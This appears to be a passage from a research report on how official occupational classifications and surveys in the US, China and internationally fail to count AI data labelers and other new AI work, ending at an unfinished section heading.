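O*NET seems to include some AI titles. Singulariki's *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, a page on a site that draws on O*NET and other public data, lists "AI Engineer" and "AI Specialist" as other names for that occupation. Singulariki's *Computer Occupations, All Other* lists "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" under that residual category. If these titles come from O*NET's own list, as seems likely, the same title falls under two codes. Rawat searched O*NET for "AI safety researcher" in June 2026. The closest result was Computer and Information Research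 Scientists, and the others included animal breeders and proofreaders.

This list does not show how many people hold each job title. As O*NET's *Job Titles* explains, the Department of Labor built the file to improve keyword searches on its websites. Each row holds an occupation's code and name, one job title, sometimes a short form of the title, and the title's sources, which can include employers' advertisements and suggestions from users. The employer survey counts people by occupation, so the nearest available figure for an "AI Engineer" listed under research scientists is the 37,200 people in that whole occupation, most of whom may have other titles. Adding up employment in the codes where "Artificial Intelligence Specialist" appears would not work either, because the total would include everyone else in those codes.

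Counting a job title directly would mean counting the people who wrote it on a survey form. The Census Bureau has those answers and has published a sample, but the sample is from 2019, before the current demand for chatbot raters and prompt engineers.

### From 54 codes to many more

AI work was already spread across many occupational codes before ChatGPT. In 2021, Diana Gehlhaus and Santiago Mutis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mapped the AI workforce across 54 SOC codes, according to *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026). They were studying the supply of AI talent, so their mapping is a poor guide to where data labelers are counted. Adding up employment in the 54 codes would not give the number of people working on AI either, because each code includes everyone in the occupation, whether or not they work on AI.

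More recent evidence suggests that AI work has spread further. Nordfors cites a 2025 finding by Lightcast, a labor market data company, that 51 percent of job advertisements listing AI skills were outside information technology. His own study of 8.2 million American résumés found that a shared AI vocabulary formed in early 2024, but the people using it stayed in their existing careers. He concludes that AI looks more like a technology spreading through many occupations than a new occupation.

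This weakens the case for a single "AI worker" code. It applies less to data labelers, because someone hired only to rate chatbot answers has no previous occupation that an occupational coder could sensibly keep her in.

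## Which AI workers do official surveys miss altogether?

A new code for data labelers, even if always applied correctly, would help count only the people a survey reaches. Many labelers freelance, label data in their spare time, or live outside the country whose companies buy the work, and official statistics can miss all of these groups.

### Freelancers

The yearly employer survey (OEWS) leaves out independent contractors (Beech 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*), so it misses most American data labelers. Oxford Economics estimated in *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from flexible annotation work in 2024, and that another 9,000 had full-time jobs in the industry. If these estimates are about right, the survey could count roughly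 one in 20 of these workers, and probably fewer, since the 9,000 likely include managers and engineers. Scale AI, which hosts the report on its website, calls its contributors "independent specialists".

Unemployment insurance records have the same gap. Employers send their state a quarterly report of what they paid each employee, and the Census Bureau turns these reports into data that follow workers from job to job. The data include raters on a contractor's payroll, but give their industry, not their occupation. A growing number of states now ask employers for job titles too, according to Beech. The data leave out freelance raters entirely. Freelancers usually can't claim unemployment benefits either, so if a platform stopped giving work to thousands of raters, the weekly count of benefit claims would hardly change.

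Tax records do cover freelancers, because companies report payments to contractors on 1099 forms. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used these forms in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* to count about 5.6 million people with platform gig income in 2023, three times as many as in 2019. Their total covers gig work of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of these people label data. Researchers also wait a year or more for tax data, and a foreign platform may not file the forms.

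### Side jobs and occasional work

Household surveys reach freelancers, but most of their questions are about a person's main job, and the American Community Survey codes only that job. Oxford Economics found that 94 percent of the American annotators it surveyed also had other professional or academic activities, so a survey limited to main jobs would probably not count many of them as annotators.

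The Current Population Survey asks whether a person has more than one job, including evening and weekend work. An accountant who rates chatbot answers for an hour on Sundays might well say no. Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues (2023) found that household surveys miscode many independent contractors, and that correcting the errors nearly doubles contractors' share, to about 15 percent of all workers. The errors were more common among people who have several jobs or work few hours, as many labelers do. They concluded that interviewers need to ask follow-up questions to find this kind of work.

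CPS questions also cover a single week, so they can miss people who do platform work irregularly. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, a study based on a national survey, found that 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work as their primary job in the past week, while 4.4 percent had done some in the past six months. The second figure is higher partly because it covers a longer period and partly because it includes side jobs.

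Labelers are also so rare that a general survey would find only a few. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the CPS sample in 2026 is 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61 percent. Interviewers expect to reach about 48,000 of those households. The country has roughly 130 million households, so each interview represents about 2,700. If 200,000 Americans label data in a year, the sample would include about 75 of them, and if a third of those were active in a given month, about 25. By chance alone, that number would fall anywhere from 15 to 35 in about 95 of 100 samples, so the estimate could be wrong by 40 percent in either direction even if everyone answered perfectly.

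### The Contingent Work Supplement

The Contingent Work Supplement (CWS), a set of extra questions added to the CPS in some years, comes closest of any federal survey to finding online pieceworkers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics told OMB in its *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey* that no other federal survey collects comparable information. The Bureau ran the supplement five times between 1995 and 2005, and again in May 2017, July 2023 and May 2025. Interviewers ask whether people expect their jobs to last, and whether they are independent contractors, on-call workers, temporary agency workers or employees of contract firms. Since 2017 they have also asked about work that people get through an app or website.

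The 2017 questions explicitly covered online piecework. The examples in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS measures electronically mediated work* include adding keywords to photos on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. But many people misunderstood the questions. One surgeon answered that he got all of his work through an app. Staff corrected the data by hand, using people's written answers. The Bureau's corrected figures showed 1.6 million platform workers, about 1 percent of the employed, and 701,000 people with online-only jobs. This still seems to be the latest official American figure for online platform work, but it includes people who take surveys for money and dates from five years before ChatGPT.

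The latest published results, for July 2023, are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024). That month, 11.9 million people were independent contractors in their main job, or 7.4 percent of all workers, and 1.9 million were contractors in a second job. These totals don't show how many of the contractors label data. The Bureau left the answers about platform work out of that release. In January 2026, its *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023* still described them as forthcoming.

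Researchers may not learn much about labelers from those answers when they come out. Interviewers asked only people who had worked, or were temporarily absent from a job, in the week before the survey, and only about their first two jobs. They apparently didn't ask what kind of work people did through the app, so researchers would have to infer it from the job's occupation code.

In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed to change this in the next round, planned for July. Its *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) would replace the separate sections on platform work in the main job and the second job with a single section of 24 questions. Interviewers would ask about the past four weeks and include people who had no job at the time of the survey. They would also ask what type of app-based work people did and how many days and hours they spent on it.

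In the version of the Contingent Worker Supplement that the Bureau tested, the interviewer chooses from twelve types of work, one of which is "Data entry/annotation, training/testing for AI" (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026, *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*). If the final questionnaire kept that category, the supplement would come closer to counting data labelers than any SOC code does.

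The count would still be rough. The category includes ordinary data entry, such as typing up invoices, and some labelers would probably be put in other categories. An interviewer who hears "AI trainer" might choose "Tutoring or training", and one who hears that a programmer corrects a model's code might choose programming. The Bureau also defines platform work as work for which an app or website connects people directly with customers. Someone who rates answers on Outlier may never learn which AI company ordered the work, so she could reasonably say that the definition doesn't describe her.

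The Bureau could avoid that problem by naming platforms, but its staff explained at the ISI World Statistics Congress that they ask about the features of the work instead. The University of Michigan's *Genesee County Toplines 2026* (2026), a local survey, names Amazon Mechanical Turk as an example in a separate question on "survey work or online tasks". People recognize a familiar name more easily, but labelers now work on many newer platforms, and a list of names soon goes out of date.

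No results from a July 2026 round seem to have appeared by early December. The Bureau took 16 months to publish its main findings from the July 2023 round. At the same pace, the 2026 findings would come out in late 2027.

### Work sent abroad

American surveys cover people who live in the United States. If an American AI company buys labels from a firm in Nairobi, the workers can appear only in Kenya's statistics, and those may miss them too. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by the German development agency GIZ and its research partner, the Aapti Institute, describes data work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Many workers there have short contracts or are paid by the task, and many have no written terms. Nondisclosure agreements are also common, which might make workers vague about their duties with interviewers.

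Business surveys find workers through their employers, so they miss data labelers who have no employer in their own country. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) identified 17 companies that use African workers to moderate content or label data. Some, including Sigma AI and Toloka AI, have no local office where a national statistics office could send a form. A household survey could still find these workers, but a coder would have to decide which clerical occupation to assign them.

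A national register can include people without an employer, but only if they sign up. India's register of informal workers, e-SHRAM, has more than 300 million people on it, according to Brookings. European statistical offices have a special set of questions on platform work for their 2026 labor force surveys. Lithuania will put these questions to a sample of 2,000 people, which would include only one or two labelers if they were as common there as Oxford Economics' estimate implies for the United States. Statistics Lithuania's *Digital Platform Employment Statistical Survey USP-01* (2025) also defines platform work as work in which a platform acts as an intermediary between workers and clients, so a labeler who never deals with a client could be as unsure how to answer as an American one.

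### How many data labelers are there?

Without an official count, people rely on figures from consultants, aid agencies and companies, or on official totals for broader groups. Some of these companies now recruit many specialists. Handshake, for example, recruits from its existing users to train AI models. The newsletter AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive* reported how many users Handshake has.

| Figure | Who it covers | Date | Basis |
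|---|---|---|---|
| 701,000 | People with online-only platform jobs, United States | May 2017 | Household survey, corrected by hand |
| About 5.6 million | People with platform gig income of any kind, United States | 2023 | Tax forms (Garin and colleagues) |
| Nearly 200,000, plus 9,000 full-time employees | People earning money from data annotation, United States | 2024 | Economic estimate, adjusted for people on several platforms (Oxford Economics) |
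| "Millions" | People whose work supports AI systems, worldwide | 2026 | General statement, not a measurement (GIZ) |
| More than 18 million | Users of Handshake | 2026 | Company claim |

Only the Oxford Economics figure is an estimate of the number of data labelers in a particular country. It comes from a report published by a large company in the industry, and the headline headcount has no range. That headcount is also probably too low by now. Handshake's yearly revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion later in the year, according to the newsletter, while Oxford Economics put the whole American market at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion in 2024. Some of that growth may have gone into higher pay for specialists rather than more workers.

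Handshake's 18 million users are people it could offer work to, and most of them may never have labeled anything. Company headcounts can also mislead. The study of African supply chains lists company sizes of 3,047,956 for Africashore, 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya. The Africashore figure is almost certainly an error, since it would make the company one of the largest employers in the world. The other two are probably the worldwide staff of the parent groups, many of whom answer customers' calls. Adding up such figures would give a total in the millions with very little relation to the number of data labelers.

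Estimates also differ in what they count. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) distinguishes between preparing data for a model, checking its output after release, and "impersonation", in which people secretly do work that customers believe an algorithm is doing. Companies have an obvious reason not to report this last group. GIZ includes content moderators, whom many companies treat as a separate workforce, while Oxford Economics includes some prompt engineering.

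None of the main countries that supply these workers seems to have a well-documented national count. The worldwide total is plausibly in the millions, but it isn't clear from the evidence whether it is two million or 20 million.

### Pay, hours and second jobs

An Oxford Economics survey of about 900 annotators in the United States found that 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, about twice the share in the whole workforce, and that 16 percent were looking for a job. Among all the annotators surveyed, 94 percent cited income as a reason for taking up the work, and 91 percent cited flexibility.

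The market estimate gives a rough upper limit on average pay. If annotators had received all of the $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, the 209,000 people in the industry would have averaged about $13,000 to $24,000 each in 2024. They must have received less, because companies keep a share and some of the money goes to workers abroad. Earning $24,000 would take six weeks of full-time work at the $100 an hour that Charan's advertisement offered, or about 23 hours a week all year at $20 an hour. The average annotator therefore could not have been earning a full-time living from this work. Some of their hours may also have been unpaid, as workers on Outlier told AlgorithmWatch.

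To test the new supplement questions, Kaplan and colleagues recruited 472 people in December 2025 from a web panel whose members take short surveys for pay. Of the 248 who described work they did through an app, 27.0 percent chose data entry and AI training, the most common category, and 15.3 percent chose delivery. App workers who gave a number averaged 5.0 days a week and 4.8 hours a day. About 63 percent had no other paid work.

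These app workers look much more dependent on platforms than Oxford Economics' annotators, nearly all of whom were doing something else as well. The difference may be partly real, since the panel included delivery workers and others who don't label data, but it is probably due in large part to how each group was recruited. People who take surveys for money are unusually likely to do other small online jobs, and the Bureau deliberately sought out gig workers and freelancers for its test. The test was meant to check whether people understood the questions, and the Bureau did not use the answers to estimate how common the work is.

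Applying the panel's percentages to the whole country would give a very misleading total. Garin and colleagues counted about 5.6 million people with platform income in 2023, and 27 percent of that is 1.5 million, more than seven times Oxford Economics' estimate. To estimate a total, a researcher needs to know each person's chance of being in the sample. A sample drawn from platforms leaves out people without accounts and may give someone with accounts on four platforms four chances of being selected. A platform's total number of accounts would help only if the researcher could also remove inactive accounts and match people across platforms.

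The CPS avoids this problem because it samples households instead of platform users, but it samples too few to find enough labelers for a reliable estimate. Cutting the margin of error from 40 percent to 10 percent would take about 16 times as many interviews, or roughly 770,000 households.

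## Have other countries recognised AI work sooner?

China added "artificial intelligence trainer" to its national list of occupations in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The job covers much of what American raters do. The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security, which keeps the list, has added further AI entries in each of the past three years.

The Chinese list differs from the SOC, though, because the ministry uses it mainly to train and certify workers. Nobody seems to have published how many AI trainers China has. The current version of ISCO, the classification that would let countries compare such figures, dates from 2008, and the ILO plans to present its replacement in 2028.

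### The AI entries on China's list

The current edition of the list dates from 2022, and the ministry has added to it since. In July 2024, 134 of its occupations, or 8 percent, were marked as "green", according to Global Times' *19 fresh professions released in China to keep pace with demand* (2024). That implies about 1,700 occupations in total, roughly twice the SOC's 867, so a small or specialized job probably has a better chance of getting its own entry.

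An entry looks much like one in the SOC, with a code, a definition and a list of main tasks. A draft of the 2025 additions, *检验检测管理工程技术人员等职业信息* (2025), proposed an occupation for specialists in elderly care under the code 2-07-11-04. The entry listed seven tasks, from assessing an old person's needs to researching care.

The level below the occupation is the *gongzhong* (工种), which English-language reports translate as "specialty", "job type" or "type of work". A specialty has an official name but belongs to a larger occupation, somewhat as a coronary care nurse belongs under Registered Nurses in the SOC. The main AI entries appear at both levels.

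| Year | Entry | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AI engineering technician | Occupation (2-02-10-09) |
| 2020 | AI trainer | Occupation (4-04-05-05) |
| 2024 | Generative AI system operator | Occupation |
| 2025 | Generative AI systems tester | Specialty |
| 2026 | Embodied intelligence robot application technician | Occupation |
| 2026 | AI agent developer | Specialty |

The ministry released 11 occupations and 23 specialties on September 9, 2026. Agent developers are among the specialties, according to 吴 (2026), *反映新技术发展方向 具身智能机器人应用技术员等11个新职业正式发布*, in Science and Technology Daily. They belong under generative AI system operators, according to 闪电新闻's *新群像来了｜智能体开发员* (2026). Readers of English news could easily mistake agent developers for an occupation, because Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026) mentions them in the same sentence as corporate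 sustainability planners, who did become an occupation.

AI trainers use "data labeling, algorithm optimization, and system maintenance" to improve AI systems, according to China Daily's *AI opens new employment windows* (2026). Rachael Sawyer, who rated Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic, would probably be classified as an AI trainer in China. So would someone who tunes algorithms, which usually takes more technical training and pays better. If China published an average wage for AI trainers, that average might describe neither group well.

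The code also groups AI trainers with computer programmers and software testers, whose codes begin with the same three parts, 4-04-05. American coders, by contrast, probably put most data labelers among office and administrative workers. A researcher comparing clerical employment in the two countries would then count labelers in one total but not the other.

Frequent additions to a classification create overlapping occupations. At the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, young workers wear virtual reality goggles and use joysticks to guide humanoid robots through thousands of repetitions of tasks such as pouring water. The recordings become training data, so the work is a physical form of data labeling. The robot technicians listed in 2026 collect such data by remote control, but they also fine-tune models, install robots on site and monitor them. A worker who only repeats the movements does a small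 part of that job and could just as reasonably be classified as an AI trainer.

The closest entry for prompt engineers is probably the generative AI system operator. No entry in the table is meant for people who direct or check AI agents as they work, although the tester's job comes fairly close. China has moved furthest on data labeling, which is also the kind of AI work with the best case for an SOC code.

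### A new batch every year

The ministry began recognizing new occupations in 2018 and has released one or two batches a year since 2019, according to a Beijing News report, *12个新职业向社会公示，AI、低空经济等催生哪些新岗位？* (吴, 2026). By September 2026 it had added 121 occupations in eight batches. The last SOC revision, which covered a similar number of years, added a net 27. The Chinese figure counts only additions, but the difference in pace is still large.

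The latest batch took a year. The ministry invited proposals in September 2025. Experts reviewed them, and the ministry asked other central government bodies for written opinions. It then published a draft with 12 new occupations and took public comments until July 17, 2026 (张, 2026, *12个新职业向社会公示*, Xinhua). The final list, in September 2026, had 11 occupations, one fewer than the draft. In 2025 the draft and the final list both had 17 occupations and 42 specialties, which suggests that public comment changes little. The American revision, by comparison, still has no draft.

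The ministry can move faster partly because it has fewer requirements. Wang Xiaojun, a deputy director in the department responsible, has said that a new occupation must not already be on the list, must have a certain number of workers and must require skills. Proposers apparently don't have to show that a survey could find those workers, which is one of the main requirements for an SOC code. The ministry also doesn't seem to worry about keeping employment data comparable over time, and it would have little reason to if it publishes no employment figures by occupation.

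The ministry also favors certain fields, which for the 2025 call included AI, advanced manufacturing, elderly and child care, and the "low-altitude economy" (businesses such as drone delivery). An AI job therefore has an advantage it wouldn't get from OMB, so the number of AI entries reflects industrial policy as well as the labor market. The ministry counts more than 20 of the 72 occupations it added from 2021 to 2025 as related to AI. It presumably uses a broad definition, which may include jobs such as testing self-driving and connected vehicles.

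Chinese cities can act before the national government. Shanghai's labor bureau invites proposals for skilled jobs missing from the national list (上海市人力资源和社会保障局, *关于开展新职业征集工作的通知*, 2025). A company or an individual can propose a job through a district labor office or the city department for the industry. Experts assess the proposal, the city asks the ministry for its view, and the public can object. If the ministry agrees and no one objects, Shanghai can start writing a training standard for the job.

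### Training, certificates and subsidies

Once an occupation is on the national list, the ministry writes a standard that sets out the tasks, knowledge and skills the job requires. Schools and training companies can build courses on the standard, and assessors can test people against it. In October 2026, Wu Liduo, the ministry official in charge of vocational skills, said this would give workers a clearer path from training to a certificate, promotion and higher pay (Guo, 2026, *China to expand training for new occupations as industries evolve*). The ministry had issued 56 standards so far that year and planned to write or revise more than 200 between 2026 and 2030.

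China's human resources ministry listed AI engineering technicians as an occupation in 2019, but the standard for them, 人力资源和社会保障部's *人工智能工程技术人员国家职业技术技能标准* (2021), came two years later. It divides the occupation into junior, intermediate and senior grades. A state institute for electronics standards led the drafting, and the other drafters included Beihang University and the search company Baidu. The tasks in AI jobs may change during a two-year wait.

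A listing can also bring money. Shanghai's training subsidies for 2026 cover AI trainers, whose code appears in 上海市人力资源和社会保障局's *关于发布《上海市职业技能提升补贴目录（2026 年）》的通知* (2026). By May 2026 the city had classed AI trainers as a scarce, highly skilled occupation, according to China Daily. Its latest list of scarce occupations, 上海市人力资源和社会保障局's *关于发布《上海市急需紧缺高技能人才职业（工种）目录（2026 年）》的通知* (2026), took effect in August. Workers in occupations on that list can benefit from the city's policies for attracting talent, whereas an SOC code would not bring an American rater training subsidies or similar benefits.

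The closest American counterpart to China's list is the Department of Labor's list of occupations for apprenticeships. China announced its generative AI system operators on July 31, 2024, 19 days before the Office of Apprenticeship approved "Prompt Engineer", so by this comparison it was barely ahead on this kind of work. Its lead on data labeling is much larger, since its AI trainer entry dates from 2020 and the United States seems to have nothing similar, even for apprenticeships.

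### Listed, but apparently not counted

China's National Bureau of Statistics has some part in the list. Its general office issued the 2019 notice on AI engineering technicians jointly with the general offices of the labor ministry and the market regulator, and the same three bodies released the 2024 batch. The bureau therefore probably accepts the entries as official occupations, but that doesn't mean it asks about them in surveys or publishes results at that level of detail.

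China's last census was in late 2020, the year the ministry listed AI trainers, and the next is due in 2030. Between censuses, statisticians depend on sample surveys, which don't measure rare occupations well in any country.

The ministry's announcements suggest that it does not know how many people work in the new occupations. In September 2026 it said that China now had 113 digital occupations and 142 green ones. To show the importance of digital work, it cited a statistics bureau figure that the core digital industries produced 14.09 trillion yuan in 2025, about a tenth of the economy (Li, 2026, *Digital, green professions lead list of updated jobs*, China Daily). A headcount would help the ministry show that new occupations create jobs, so it would have good reason to publish one if it had one.

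Certificate numbers are the closest thing to a count of AI trainers. In Shanghai, 16,300 people took part in AI trainer assessments in 2025, and nearly 11,000 of them received certificates, according to China Daily. These figures are a useful record of training, and American statistics offer less on any AI job. But some people who earn a certificate may never work as AI trainers, particularly where the city helps pay for the course, and other people may label data for years without taking the test. The figures also cover one rich city that has made the job a priority, so they can't be scaled up to a national total.

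### A forecast of 300,000 to 500,000 jobs

Chinese news reports often give a forecast instead of employment data, saying that each new occupation will provide jobs for 300,000 to 500,000 people in its early stages. Xinhua's *Amid tech boom, young Chinese gear up for new job opportunities* (2026) attributed the forecast to the ministry. Five days later, China Daily attributed the same range to "experts". Neither report explained the basis for it.

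Taken literally, the forecast implies that the 72 occupations the ministry added from 2021 to 2025 would provide 21.6 to 36 million jobs, and that the 20 or so related to AI would provide 6 to 10 million. China's target for 2026 is about 12 million new urban jobs, so the 72 occupations would account for roughly two to three years of the country's job creation. The forecast for each occupation is presumably an average, since incense making, which joined the list in 2026, seems unlikely to add 300,000 jobs soon.

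The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's rule that an occupation must already have workers before it can be listed. Some of the 300,000 to 500,000 people would have been doing the job anyway, perhaps under another title. A listing might still create some jobs, for example by making it easier for employers to find trained staff. Measuring that effect would require counts of the people doing the work before and after the listing, and nobody seems to have published either.

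Early recognition has given Chinese AI trainers an official name, a recognized certificate and, at least in Shanghai, public money for training. American data labelers have none of these benefits. Despite the recognition, economists have no reliable way to tell whether the Chinese occupation is growing, what it pays or whether AI is starting to replace the people who do it.

### ISCO's next edition

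The ILO's timetable looks more like OMB's than China's. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians, where governments, employers and workers agree on standards for labor statistics, meets every five years. In 2018 it gave the ILO a mandate to revise ISCO, and in June 2021 the ILO formed a working group, with observers from international and regional organizations. The group's members include India and Rwanda, which are in two of the regions where GIZ described data work, so countries that supply this labor have at least some say in the revision.

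The working group spent 2024 mostly on difficult conceptual questions, and in 2025 the ILO turned to the treatment of skills and the structure of the list, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee of Experts on International Statistical Classifications* (2025). The ILO planned to continue this work through 2026 and 2027 and present the result to the conference in 2028. Any decision on new occupations, including data labelers, would have to be made in that period. The new edition would then arrive twenty years after ISCO-08, which came twenty years after ISCO-88.

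Work on the last update went faster. According to a 2008 United Nations paper, the conference requested it in 2003 and wanted it by late 2007, so that countries could use the new list in their censuses around 2010. That allowed about four years, compared with ten this time. The current revision may be taking longer partly because it is more ambitious and has reopened questions about skill. The answers will help determine whether AI trainers are classified with clerks or with technicians.

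Even a well-timed revision may not give data labelers their own group, because ISCO-08 covers the whole world's work with about a quarter as many groups as China has occupations. The ILO could instead name labelers as an example within a broader clerical or technical group. That would at least put them in the same group everywhere, though the published figure for that group would still include other workers.

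*Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026), a paper for an international conference of official statisticians in May, describes growing pressure on national offices to modernize their classifications while keeping them comparable across countries. It proposes ways to improve ISCO-08 so that it captures new occupations and jobs changed by generative AI. A country that adds its own AI occupation gets better national figures, but they may not be comparable with any other country's.

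AI could have an international code as a subject of study a year before the ILO presents any new occupation connected with it. A review panel for the international classification of education, which sorts courses and degrees, recommended covering emerging fields such as AI. UNESCO, the UN agency responsible, expects to adopt the revised version in 2027.

Other lists don't offer an easy way around ISCO. The European Commission keeps ESCO, a multilingual list of occupations and skills that employment services use to match people with jobs. ESCO is more detailed than ISCO, but it attaches each of its occupations to an ISCO-08 group. If the Commission added an occupation for data labelers, job centers across Europe could use the same name for the work, but official statistics at the ISCO level would still report the workers under an existing group. Having a separate national system doesn't by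 itself make a country faster either, since Canada has its own list and gave data scientists a code (21211) only in 2021, three years after the United States did.

After the ILO presents the new ISCO, each country that uses it has to adapt its own list, translate the definitions, update its job title index and train coders. If the conference accepts the new edition in 2028, countries would have about two years before the censuses due around 2030. Those censuses are probably the first in which several countries could count data labelers under one definition, if the ILO writes one.

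## How much new work did past classifications record late?

The Census Bureau adds new job titles to its index but files nearly all of them under codes that also cover other jobs, so a job can be on record without having its own code. Economists compare old and new editions of the index to find new work, meaning employment in job titles that an earlier edition did not contain. By the best recent count, almost one American worker in five has a job title that the index lacked in 1970.

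### From a written answer to a new title

Clerks are usually the ones who notice a new job. When several people write a title that doesn't match anything in the index, the clerks report it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

"Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index this way in the 2000 edition. People had worked on AI for decades, but too few for the Bureau to list them separately from other computer scientists. The Bureau filed the new title under "Computer scientists and systems analysts". Clerks then had an exact match for the title, but the published figures covered the whole group and didn't show how many were AI specialists.

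The Bureau doesn't mark additions to the index, so researchers have to find them by comparing editions. In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues did this for editions from 1930 to 2018. They used a program to match similar wordings, then checked the results by hand and discarded titles that only rephrased old ones. They did not count "Software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "Software developer". They kept titles that seemed to add a specialty, a tool, a method or an educational requirement. Many of these, such as "Tattooer" in the 1950 edition and "Sommelier" in 2010, have no obvious link to technology.

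The next step is to estimate how many people hold the new titles, but public census files give each person's occupation code and not their title. *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin 2011) introduced the usual solution of assuming that workers are spread evenly over the titles within a code. If 10 of a code's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers are counted as doing new work. The median code in 2000 had 33 titles. In a code of that size, the method would assign 3 percent of the workers to a title like "Artificial intelligence specialist", whether ten people or half the occupation held it.

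Some codes consisted almost entirely of new titles. In 2000, 29 of the 30 titles for network systems and data communications analysts were missing from the 1990 index, including "web designer" and "chat room host". The working paper version of the article, Lin (2009), tests the assumption that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles. It uses an unusual version of the April 1971 Current Population Survey, which gave workers' detailed titles as well as their codes. The share of new titles in an occupation explained 64 percent of the variation in the share of workers who held them, or 87 percent when Lin included only titles that appeared in the survey. But most new titles had almost no workers, so the assumption is reasonable for comparing occupations but of little use for any single title.

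### Two series that disagree

Lin estimated that 8.5 percent of workers in 1980 did work missing from a 1965 list of titles. In 1990, 8.2 percent did work missing from a 1977 list, and in 2000, 4.4 percent did work missing from the 1990 list. In 2024, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

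Most of the difference comes from the length of the period, since Autor's team looked back 78 years and Lin only 10 to 15. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the 2024 study's data to calculate shares for shorter periods. It measures labor input in full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. The paper also models how late records of new work make job losses look larger. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI models.

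| Year of measurement | Lin: share in new work | From the 2024 study's data: share in new work |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | – | 9.7% (titles added in the 1930s) |
| 1950 | – | 26.7% (titles added in the 1940s) |
| 1980 | 8.5% (missing from 1965 list) | – |
| 1990 | 8.2% (missing from 1977 list) | 3.8% (titles added in the 1980s) |
| 2000 | 4.4% (missing from 1990 list) | 11.4% (titles added in the 1990s) |
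| 2018 | – | 9.9% (titles added from 2000 to 2018) |

The shares in the last column can't be added up, because each is a share of a different year's workforce.

The two series still disagree where they overlap. Lin's estimate is more than twice the other for 1990 and less than half of it for 2000. Different source lists are a likely cause of the 1990 gap. Lin used the census index only for 2000. For earlier years he used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalog of nearly 13,000 titles that O*NET later replaced. The Census Bureau added few titles to its 1990 index, probably for administrative reasons, so a job that emerged in the 1980s could be in the *Dictionary* but not in the index. Some of those jobs probably entered the index in 2000, which would make its count of new work too low for the 1980s and too high for the 1990s.

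That can't explain the gap for 2000, because both estimates compare the 1990 and 2000 editions of the census index. The gap more likely comes from which titles the researchers accepted as new. Lin used Census Bureau documents to rule out reworded titles and counted 840 of 30,900 titles as new, while Autor's team matched wordings and then made its own judgments. Such choices can change the count a great deal. Lin's preferred list of new titles in the 1991 *Dictionary* has 830 entries, while an alternative list he made with a different procedure has 89.

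Lin warns against comparing his figures over time, though they also seem to show new work slowing down. His lists are 12, 14 and 10 years apart, and dividing his figures by those gaps gives about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 percent of workers a year. This decline is gentler than in the original figures, and the change of source could explain some of it.

### Counting people instead of titles

The Census Bureau keeps the words that people write on its forms, and researchers can apply to use them in a secure facility. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) used the confidential answers of more than 18 million workers to the American Community Survey for 2011 and 2014 to 2023. A program matched each answer to the closest index title under the same code. If that title was new and its wording overlapped enough with the answer, the researchers counted the person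 as doing new work.

They found that 18.3 percent of workers held titles added since 1970. Assuming an even spread, they got about one in three. That assumption gives a new title its full share of workers immediately, although a new job may take years to fill and some never do. The direct count is probably a little low, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

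The direct count also casts doubt on the table's figure of 26.7 percent for 1950. The Bureau had reorganized the index, which made additional titles look new. Using the written answers in the 1950 census, Autor and colleagues found that only 7.2 percent of workers held titles added since 1930, even though that period is twice as long as the one the table's figure covers.

The 60 percent figure is probably too high as well, because it assumes an even spread and includes the titles added in the 1940s. It is hard to say by how much, since nobody seems to have recounted the whole period since 1940 from written answers. The old method is still useful for finding the broad groups where new work is concentrated, but it is less reliable for estimating the share of new work within one group. It overstates that share in sales and understates it in health services.

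Even a direct count of new titles depends on when clerks add them to the index. In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle", and in 1910 as "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition. Autor and colleagues checked how often new titles appeared in digitized books and found that the typical title entered the index around the decade when its use peaked, by which time the job was already well known.

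The count for 2011 to 2023 uses the 2018 edition, so it leaves out any title that emerged later. A prompt engineer who answered the survey in 2023 would not count as doing new work unless the program matched the answer to some other recent title.

Comparing titles also doesn't reveal when the tasks under an old title change. Esposito and Zhang give the example of a lawyer or an analyst who keeps the same title while moving from writing routine documents to checking AI output. Most AI supervision arises this way, so even a perfectly updated index would reveal little of it. The Bureau also rarely removes old titles, since respondents may still write them. Comparing editions can therefore show which jobs appeared but not which ones disappeared.

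### Who gets new work, and what it pays

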